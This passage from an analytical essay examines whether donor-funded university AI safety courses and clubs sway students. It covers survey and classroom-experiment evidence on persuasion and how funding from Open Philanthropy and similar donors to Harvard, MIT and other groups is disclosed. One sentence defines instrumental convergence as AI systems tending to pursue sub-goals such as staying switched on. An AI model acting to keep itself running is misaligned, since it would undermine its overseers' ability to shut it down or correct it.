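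Few programmes will pass or fail outright. Siegel (2009), in *Open-mindedness, Critical Thinking, and Indoctrination*, endorses the view that closed-mindedness comes in degrees and that people can recover from it. Taylor (2017), in *Indoctrination and Social Context*, looks at the whole system of teaching around a student. On that approach, a one-sided seminar would be less worrying at a university where people on the other side also teach.

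The philosopher Sonia Maria Pavel doubts that any neutral test can work. In *The Limits of “Indoctrination” Talk* (Blog of the APA, 2026), she points out that a student taking one course in political philosophy can't judge whether the syllabus includes the right philosophers, and might have to become a professional philosopher to do so. She is right that somebody has to use judgement about the subject to decide which objections are best. But people who disagree about extinction can often agree on who the strongest critics are, and can check whether students read them.

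### Surveys, careers and self-selection

The most direct survey evidence on AI risk comes from a public lecture at Harvard in March 2026 by Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares spoke for 13 minutes, answered questions and counterarguments from Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, for 35 minutes, and then answered the audience for another 13. Soares and Kestin surveyed people before and after the event, and *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports matched answers from 89 of the roughly 180 who attended.

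They took their main question from the 2023 survey of AI researchers, but told people to assume that AI companies would carry on largely unimpeded. Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 gave a higher answer the second time, and six gave a lower one. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but the survey offered only seven ranges, so a few people switching ranges could move the median by 20 points.

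Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Nine of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject raised their estimates and none lowered them, for an average rise of 12 points. Two of the ten self-described experts lowered their estimates, and none raised them.

This is decent evidence that an hour of argument can change an audience's answers, but weak evidence about university teaching, since only four of the 89 participants were undergraduates. Participants answered the second survey at the event, where some may have felt they ought to sound more worried, as Kestin and Soares acknowledge. Nobody surveyed them again a month later. The study also had no comparison group, and one of the researchers did the persuading.

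The same survey shows how much the results depend on who attends. Before Soares spoke, 93% of the 89 respondents already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and afterwards 96% did. In a 2024 survey of 273 Harvard undergraduates, about 40% agreed with the same statement. Age and the two years between the surveys probably explain some of the gap. But anyone who surveyed the audience only after the lecture, and compared it with the undergraduates, could credit the lecture with a rise of 56 points when agreement in the audience had risen by three.

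Courses for volunteers have this problem every term. Suppose 100 students sign up for an introduction to AI safety and 60 are already worried about AI. At the end, 70 are worried. The course can't claim the whole 70, because most of that worry was there at the start. Even the rise of ten may owe nothing to the course, since an alarming new model could have come out in the fifth week. To find out, the organisers need similar students who did not take the course, such as applicants on a waiting list. If worry on the waiting list rose from 60 to 68 in every 100, the estimated effect of the course is:

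$$(70-60)-(68-60)=2$$

If worry among students on the waiting list also reached 70, the estimated effect of the course is zero. If their worry fell to 55, the estimate is 15. A study without a comparison group can therefore understate a course's influence as well as exaggerate it.

Drop-out can raise the share of worried students without anyone changing their mind. If a course starts with 60 worried students and 40 unworried ones, and 20 of the unworried stop coming, the worried share rises from 60% to 75%. Dave suspected something like this at Columbia. Kestin and Soares avoided this problem by comparing only people who had answered both times.

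Some course designers acknowledge these limits. *A Discipline-Agnostic AI Literacy Course for Academic Research* (2026) describes surveys of students' confidence at the start and end of a course, and says that results from one group without a control are not "causal evidence" that the teaching worked. In BlueDot Impact's *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective*, the organisers say that measuring their effect on the world is very difficult. They rely instead on measures such as attendance, ratings of the materials and participants' own sense of what they understood, all of which could be high even for a participant who disagreed with every reading.

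Career changes are easier to count than changes in belief. The organisers of BlueDot's 2022 alignment course found that 123 of its graduates, 37% of the cohort, were later working roughly full-time on AI safety, up from 18 when the course began. They estimated that only 20 of the 105 newcomers, or 6% of the cohort, would have been doing something else without the course, though they believed it had also helped the others.

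Even the figure of 20 is uncertain, because it rests on the plans people reported in 2022 and their answers to a later survey, and few people know what they would have done without the teaching. It also measures jobs rather than beliefs, and someone who was already convinced may have needed only contacts. The number is small for critics who fear mass conversion, but it might greatly please a donor hoping to add a few dozen researchers to a tiny field.

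The *Harvard Undergraduate Survey on Generative AI* (2024) found that students who had taken a computer science class on AI were more likely to say that extinction risk deserves serious attention. The class may have persuaded them, or students who already took AI seriously may have enrolled. The question covered AI classes in general, so even if the teaching changed students' views, donors may have played no part.

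### Experiments on teaching in other subjects

The experiment most similar to a class on AI risk taught students about the ethics of eating meat. In *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) divided 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes at the University of California, Riverside, into two groups for a week. One group read a ten-page article by the philosopher James Rachels arguing that eating meat is wrong, and could watch an 11-minute video with footage of factory farms. The other group read an article by Peter Singer on giving to charity, a subject much closer to effective altruism. Students in both groups then had a 50-minute discussion led by a teaching assistant.

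About a week later, 43% of the meat group agreed that eating the meat of factory-farmed animals is unethical, compared with 29% of the charity group. The researchers also obtained 13,642 campus food receipts for 495 of the students. Among purchases of at least $4.99, the share containing meat fell from 52% to 45% in the meat group and stayed at 52% in the charity group. Singer and Bradford Cokelet had predicted a substantial fall, while Eric Schwitzgebel had predicted that they would detect no effect, so at least one of the three researchers had no stake in the result.

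The teaching had some features that critics dislike in the clubs. Students read only one side, and the teaching assistants had volunteered for their topics. Everyone who taught the meat sections was a vegetarian, though they raised arguments on both sides in discussion. According to Scientific American, Schwitzgebel suspected that being around these teachers mattered most and rational argument least, while his co-authors thought reason might have mattered more. If Schwitzgebel is right, a club with an excellent reading list could still persuade students mainly through the people they meet there.

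Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2023), in *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, tried to find out what had caused the earlier change. This time 730 students read Rachels, only half saw a film, and the teaching assistants' diets varied. Agreement that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical rose from 37% to 54%, with no difference between students who saw the film and those who didn't. The study had no comparison group for these opinions, but it did have one for food purchases, which were tracked through receipts. Meat fell from 30% to 23% of purchases among 113 students in the classes and held steady among 226 students outside them.

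Whether such changes last is less clear. The psychologist Nina Strohminger said "easy come, easy go" when discussing the first Riverside study. The pandemic stopped the researchers from following students for a year or more, but they describe an experiment by Jalil and colleagues on 215 economics students at Occidental College, some of whom had a class on the climate effects of meat and the health benefits of eating less of it. Meat fell from about 58% to 54% of those students' purchases, then gradually returned to roughly its old level by the end of the academic year.

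A gap of 14 points means one reading and one discussion changed the answers of three or four students in a class of 25. A class on AI risk could plausibly change as many, but perhaps not all in the same direction. The researchers chose meat partly because philosophers who write about it mostly agree that eating less factory-farmed meat is better, so they expected any effect to go one way. Informed people disagree much more about extinction from AI. A good seminar might make some students more worried and others less, and a survey that reported only the average would show no effect.

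Economics offers a longer test. Several older studies found economics students more self-interested and conservative than others, but such people may be more likely to choose economics. In *Does Economics Make you Selfish?* (2019), Girardi, Mamunuru and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations using semester-long courses in intermediate microeconomics. They had good reason to expect an effect, because students spend months with models in which everyone pursues their own interest, which might make selfishness seem normal or give them an excuse for it. The researchers measured how far students departed from self-interest and what they expected of other people.

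Girardi, in *Does studying economics make you selfish and conservative?*, reports that four courses at the University of Massachusetts Amherst did not seem to affect students' preferences or policy views significantly. King's College London's *Does studying economics make you more self-centred?* (2024) answers "no", "for the most part". Students in an intermediate course have usually studied some economics before, so an earlier class might already have influenced them. The study is still a reason not to assume that students absorb the outlook behind their textbooks.

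The chance to apply the lessons directly may explain why this result differs from the finding that a two-week economics course changed American judges' rulings. The judges could use what they learned in cases they had to decide, and the Riverside students could use theirs when choosing lunch. A microeconomics student learns general techniques and isn't asked to judge whether selfishness is right. If so, Daniel Brown's course on alignment methods at Utah is more like microeconomics, and a class arguing that humanity should do more to prevent extinction is more like the Riverside class on meat.

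### When people have already made up their minds

Arguments about AI risk have much less effect on people with settled views. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, in a project that Open Philanthropy funded. The worried participants were specialists suggested by Open Philanthropy's staff and others in effective altruism. Nine of the sceptics were "superforecasters", people with outstanding records of predicting events, and the other two were specialists.

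They spent eight weeks reading, writing forecasts and debating online and by video. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median worried participant 31. Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* gives each side's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100:

| Group | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
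| Worried participants | 25% | 20% |

Even the five-point fall was due less to debate than it seems. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because AI risk had begun to get attention from politicians and the public after the release of GPT-4.

Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the deadlock. They also largely agreed about how capable AI would become. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100, and the median worried participant gave 88%. They disagreed about how fast the world changes. The worried group expected that in about 2045 AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, while the sceptics expected this in about 2450. The sceptics also distrusted long chains of theoretical reasoning and wanted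 to see dangerous behaviour demonstrated.

A smaller experiment had a similar result. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and randomly assigned each to read one of four short passages. Three warned about advanced technology, and the fourth was a news story about AI that did not mention existential risk. The warnings produced only a minor and inconclusive shift in concern. However, only about 10% of the people Field contacted replied, and reading a few paragraphs is a weak intervention.

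Field also found that the least worried experts tended to know least about AI safety. Of the whole sample, 63% knew at most the name of "instrumental convergence", the idea that advanced AI systems with different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. Field concludes that people who explain AI safety should begin with its basic concepts. Knowledge may produce worry, but worried people also have more reason to read about the subject, so the link may again reflect self-selection.

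Together with the Harvard lecture, these results suggest that teaching matters most for people who have not yet thought much about AI, including many first-year students. This gives critics a reason to care which readings come first, and conscientious teachers a reason to assign sceptical work early, before students form firm opinions.

### Whether extinction crowds out present harms

A more specific worry is that talk of extinction makes people care less about present harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in survey experiments with 10,800 people. They showed some participants headlines presenting AI as a catastrophic threat and others headlines about different aspects of AI, then asked how concerned they were about various risks.

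People who saw the catastrophic headlines remained concerned about present harms. In an announcement quoted in the article *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, Emma Hoes wrote that participants overall ranked bias, misinformation and job losses above extinction. Hoes also called the extinction scenarios "sci-fi doom" there, so sympathy with AI safety is unlikely to have biased the result. The article concludes that the claim of distraction "simply is not true".

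That goes further than the experiments support. Hoes made a narrower claim to the University of Zurich, that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of attention to present problems. The large samples and random assignment make the evidence for this claim strong, and critics should probably stop arguing that merely hearing about extinction makes people less concerned about discrimination.

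A term-long course differs from a headline in several relevant ways. A survey respondent can be very concerned about every risk at once, but a course has a fixed number of weeks, and a student can choose only a few electives and one first job. A student could finish a semester on extinction as worried about biased hiring software as before, yet know nothing about how that software works and apply only for alignment fellowships. Headlines also reach people who did not seek them out, whereas most students in these courses chose the subject, and over a term they gain friends and teachers as well as information.

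The Riverside method could test the stronger claim. A university with a large class on technology and society could randomly assign discussion sections to spend several weeks on either human extinction from AI or discrimination by AI systems, then ask all the students about both topics. Asking a year later which courses they had taken next and what work they were looking for would tell researchers more.

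## Disclosure of funding and the responses of universities

A student who knows who paid for a class or club can take that into account when judging what they hear there. The donor can publish its grants, the university can publish the gifts it receives and its agreements with donors, and the teacher or organiser can tell students directly. Donors' records mostly help journalists and researchers, who can add up the money and trace where it went. A university's records can show what the donor got in return. But a first-year student deciding whether to join a reading group is unlikely to check either, and will probably learn who funds it only if an organiser mentions it.

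The largest EA-linked donor publishes a great deal about its grants. The main American law on disclosing gifts to universities does not cover these grants. What students learn varies from club to club.

### What the donor publishes

Longterm Wiki's *University of Michigan* reproduces Open Philanthropy's notice about its grant for David Manley's course "Changing the World", next to a list of 2,625 other grants from the same donor. The notice gives the sum of $46,696, names the staff member who investigated the grant, and says the course should help students "evaluate which global causes matter most". University staff reviewed the text before publication, so Michigan knew how the donor described the course.

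Later notices give less detail. For Daniel Brown's class at Utah, Open Philanthropy stated the amount and the subject in one sentence, followed by standard wording about its call for proposals. Good Ventures describes the Princeton seminar in much the same way. But Open Philanthropy's call also linked to syllabuses for most of the 17 past grantees or teams, so outsiders can see what many of the teachers did with the money.

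Some payments affect students without appearing on any syllabus. In April 2025 Open Philanthropy gave Johns Hopkins University $94,600, according to Longterm Wiki's *Johns Hopkins University*. The money was for course buyouts, so that Professor Anqi Liu could "explore and prepare for AI safety work", and for an AI safety retreat for Liu and Liu's doctoral students. It's unclear whether Liu was preparing to teach the subject or only to research it. Either way, the grant released Liu from teaching some classes, and the students who would have taken them had no funded course to ask about.

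Grant notices are also less useful when the money passes through another organisation. Anyone can learn that Coefficient Giving is giving Kairos $50 million, but students can't tell whether any of it funds their own club unless Kairos or the club publishes that information.

### Following the money to Harvard and MIT

The Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative is one of these intermediaries. According to its announcement, its founders wanted to increase the number of talented researchers working on risks from AI. In its profile on the fundraising site Manifund, it describes itself as a "fiscal sponsor" for the AI safety student teams at Harvard and MIT. A fiscal sponsor is an established charity that receives and manages money for a group, usually because the group has no legal status of its own.

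The Harvard team's money at first took a different route. In August 2022 Open Philanthropy gave the Centre for Effective Altruism $250,000 to rent and refurbish a temporary office for the team, as Longterm Wiki's *Centre for Effective Altruism* records. Later grants went through the Initiative:

- Open Philanthropy gave $151,678 to lease office space for the Harvard team.
- Open Philanthropy gave $387,741 for the Initiative's outreach and teaching, including support for both student groups.
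- In November 2023 the Harvard team received $550,000 for education and outreach, according to Good Ventures' *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative*.
- In December 2023 Good Ventures recorded $612,470 for the MIT group's office and running costs.
- In October 2024 Good Ventures recorded $1.17 million for the running costs of both groups.

Including the first office, the total is about $3.1 million, though some of it paid for the Initiative's own work. These two clubs are among the best funded in the field, and most others have a tiny fraction of this amount.

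Tax records give a different name. Grantable's *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative Inc*, which draws on filings with the US tax authority, lists the Silicon Valley Community Foundation as the Initiative's largest funder, with $2.4 million in 2023 and 2024. That foundation holds money for many donors, who advise it where to send the money, and it then appears in the filings as the giver. Four of the grants that Open Philanthropy announced add up to the same figure. They are the three largest grants above and $66,950 that Open Philanthropy gave for a workshop for organisers of university groups:

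$$550{,}000+612{,}470+1{,}170{,}000+66{,}950=2{,}399{,}420$$

This is almost certainly the same money. Anyone who relied only on official filings would therefore have missed Open Philanthropy's role in these grants, though its own website made that role obvious.

Students at MIT can easily find out who funds MIT AI Alignment and where it stands by reading its page *About MAIA*. There, it calls itself a club "for people worried about human extinction due to AI". It states that it gets funding from Coefficient Giving, adds the donor's old name, and identifies the Initiative as its parent organisation. It also lists Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute as its faculty advisor.

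The club's home page is less direct about funding. On it, MIT AI Alignment describes itself as students "working to reduce risks from advanced AI" and promotes an eight-week introductory fellowship with free food. Members also get a 24-hour office and free computing. The home page does not mention who pays for any of this, and a student could easily apply without opening the other page.

Harvard's AI Safety Student Team sets out its views on catastrophic risk at some length in *Our Mission* but names no funder there. *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative*, the Initiative's donation page, mentions its support for both clubs but no donor. Journalists have not always identified funders either. The Harvard Crimson profiled the team in 2023 without mentioning money, though it reported that a researcher at OpenAI had helped create the curriculum. Harvard Magazine's *Strategic Planning* (2024)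 attributed the team's office and operations to "a philanthropic donor". The team may have given the magazine the donor's name, and the writer may have left it out, thinking it would mean nothing to readers.

The same article gives a good reason to include it. Gabriel Wu, who became the group's director, had expected to go into academia. He recalled that another member, Naomi Bashkansky, told him that working on AI safety was "your duty as one of the few people in the world" with the power to make a difference. Wu now plans a career in the field. Bashkansky clearly meant it, and nothing suggests that a donor prompted her to say it. But if a club can help to change someone's career, its members could reasonably want to know who funds it.

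None of this amounts to concealment. The Harvard group is open about its purpose, more so than the Stanford organiser whose email left out effective altruism, and the donor's grant notices name the team. A student could find these notices in a minute by searching for the club on the donor's website, but a newcomer has no particular reason to search there.

A club can also disclose its funding accurately without telling newcomers much. One student organiser credits "funding and mentorship from Kairos's Pathfinder Fellowship" on a personal website, *A TAIS*. People already in the field will know that Coefficient Giving funds Kairos, but a newcomer probably won't.

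### What the course grants asked teachers to disclose

Open Philanthropy required teachers to report back to it on their courses, but its call did not require them to tell students about the grant, so students might not have known about the funding.

Teachers could still mention the funding themselves. Calvin Baker acknowledged the grant when he posted the Princeton reading list online, so readers of that post knew who had paid. What students heard about it in the seminar depended on him and Adam Elga.

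A single line on the syllabus would be enough to disclose the funding. If the donor demanded that line, it would be dictating part of the syllabus, though a harmless part. A university could avoid this problem by asking every teacher with outside funding to include the line.

### Why American law misses most of this money

Section 117 of the US Higher Education Act requires universities to disclose gifts and contracts worth $250,000 or more in a calendar year from a single foreign source, according to the U.S. Department of Education's *Reporting Deadline for Section 117 of the Higher Education Act of 1965* (2026). Smaller payments from the same source count towards that total.

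The government has been enforcing this law more actively. In May 2025 it began investigating the University of Pennsylvania over reports of inaccurate disclosures, according to The Daily Pennsylvanian's *Education Department launches new foreign funding disclosure portal for universities* (2025). A new reporting system opened on 2 January 2026, with a public website for looking up foreign gifts. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) reported that the State Department agreed in February to help run the scheme.

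The Department of Education had planned to name all previously reported foreign sources on 15 July 2026. The day before, it decided to name only 92 that appear on US government lists, and to show which universities their transactions involved. It postponed the full list to 29 July, then 12 August, then 26 August.

Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures are American, so the law does not apply to their gifts. Jaan Tallinn is Estonian, and a large gift in his own name to an American university might count as foreign. But Cornell, the only American university in his fund's 2025 round, was due to receive $170,000, so his total for the year would be below the threshold unless he gave Cornell more.

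Deleting the word "foreign" from the law would require universities to disclose only some of this funding. Stanford would have to report Open Philanthropy's three main grants to the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, provided that the university itself received them. The course grants at Princeton, Illinois, Utah and Washington would be far too small to qualify on their own. The money for the Harvard and MIT clubs would not be covered, whatever the amount, because the universities never received it.

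The rules at Yale and George Mason restrict what a donor can demand, but they don't require the university to tell students who paid for a course. The Canadian professors' association wants universities to publish their larger agreements, but its $250,000 threshold would exclude nearly every course grant.

### Whether knowing the funder helps

Disclosure works only if people adjust for it sensibly. In a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, volunteers guessed the value of the coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it close up. Some advisers earned more when the volunteer guessed too high. Advisers who had to disclose this exaggerated more than those who didn't, perhaps because they felt they had given fair warning. Volunteers who were told about the payments discounted the advice too little, and their guesses were worse than those of volunteers who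 were not told.

A professor with a course grant is in a different position, because the professor's pay does not depend on how many students leave worried about AI. The direction of any bias is also harder to guess. A student who hears that Open Philanthropy paid for the Princeton seminar might wrongly assume that the seminar left out critics, though it assigned several. Another might dismiss a sound argument because a billionaire paid for the summer the teacher spent preparing it.

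Disclosing the donor's name is more useful for raising questions than for correcting bias. It gives students a reason to ask what someone who disagreed with the donor would have assigned. They still need that reading, and a teacher who provides it helps them more than one who only names the donor.

### How universities have responded

The closest Stanford came to a public reassurance was in 2023, when Paul Edwards said the new alignment course would be "a regular Stanford class", with no students or outside experts teaching it, according to the Anchorage Daily News. But Edwards was one instructor and was not announcing a policy, and his description did not rule out donor funding.

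Some universities have welcomed the student groups. Tom Conte, an associate dean at Georgia Tech, credited the campus AI safety group with putting the university "at the forefront of that conversation" about responsible AI. A doctoral student there, Glenn Matlin, compared the group to an extra lab and said he used it to recruit undergraduates for his research. Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, which studies the internet and society, worked with the Harvard team on a three-day conference about artificial general intelligence. Open Philanthropy funded the event in May 2025 with $140,000, again paid to the Initiative, according to Longterm Wiki's *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative*. That September the Berkman Klein Center (2025) promoted the team's mailing list at its open house.

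University centres have good academic reasons to recommend student clubs. Wu told Harvard Magazine that no class at Harvard addressed the subject "in the way that we think of it", and a club can change its readings much faster than a department can approve a course. But when a centre recommends a club, students may assume that someone at the university has looked into it. In early 2024 the Harvard team was not an officially recognised student organisation.

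Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy closed the Future of Humanity Institute, which Nick Bostrom had directed since 2005, on 16 April 2024. The institute researched existential risk and was one of the movement's intellectual centres. Its donors included Open Philanthropy and Elon Musk, who gave £1 million in 2015. In its own account, the institute blames its closure on growing "administrative headwinds" within the faculty. In 2020, the faculty stopped the institute from raising money or hiring, and in late 2023 decided not to renew the remaining staff's contracts.

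Oxford called this a difficult decision, thanked the researchers and gave no reason. According to Longterm Wiki, the faculty has never publicly explained why it imposed the freeze, so the explanations come from the institute's side. Anders Sandberg, a former senior researcher there, described "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy" in Cherwell, an Oxford student newspaper. The institute also complained about the work it took to get one small grant paid into its account after both the funder and the university had approved it. But in its final report, the institute conceded that it had put too little effort into university politics.

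The dates partly rule out reading the institute's closure as a judgment on effective altruism. The freeze began two years before FTX collapsed and three years before Bostrom's old racist message came to light, so neither scandal can explain it. Either could have influenced the 2023 decision about contracts, but nobody at Oxford has said so. The university also doesn't seem to have turned against this kind of money in general, since Tallinn's fund recommended a grant to another Oxford group in 2025. Because the institute was a research centre, its closure is little evidence of what Oxford would do if a donor offered to pay for a course.

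### The case for telling students, and the objection

The main argument for stronger disclosure is that it would burden teachers very little. A sentence on a syllabus or sign-up page takes a minute to write, leaves the teacher free to assign anything, and reaches the people the funding is meant to reach. It would also help honest teachers, because someone who named the donor in the first week could answer a suspicious student much better than someone whose grant was discovered in the tenth.

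The main objection is that critics demand disclosure for one set of donors but not for others. Chen and Im report in *OpenAI Donates $50 Million for AI Use in Research at Harvard* that Harvard was among 15 institutions to share $50 million from OpenAI for the use of AI in research. If OpenAI divided the money evenly, each institution would receive about $3.3 million, slightly more than Open Philanthropy's grants for the Harvard and MIT clubs. OpenAI sells AI systems and has an obvious interest in how students and professors see them. It would be hard to defend a rule that required a philosophy seminar to disclose funding from Coefficient Giving but did not require a computer science project to disclose funding from OpenAI.

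Effective altruists have another reason to be wary, because Trump administration officials have used the movement's name as an insult since September 2026. Critics quoted by Forlini call this campaign a distraction from growing public concern about AI. In that climate, a line about funding can look like an accusation. Openness can also make a group an easier target. Wang connected Encode AI to the movement through Encode's own published list of supporters, and cited the Forecasting Research Institute's statement that Coefficient Giving provides most of its money.

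This argument supports a general disclosure rule better than it supports secrecy. A university could ask every teacher and club to name any outside donor who paid for the course, the teacher's time, or the club's office and food. It could leave out general endowments and tuition, since they fund the whole university and naming them wouldn't inform a student about a particular class. The same one-line disclosure would apply to OpenAI, the Koch Foundation and Coefficient Giving.

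Organisers may fear that a line disclosing their funding would put students off. MIT AI Alignment has published one and counts more than 300 active members, although some of them have probably never seen it.
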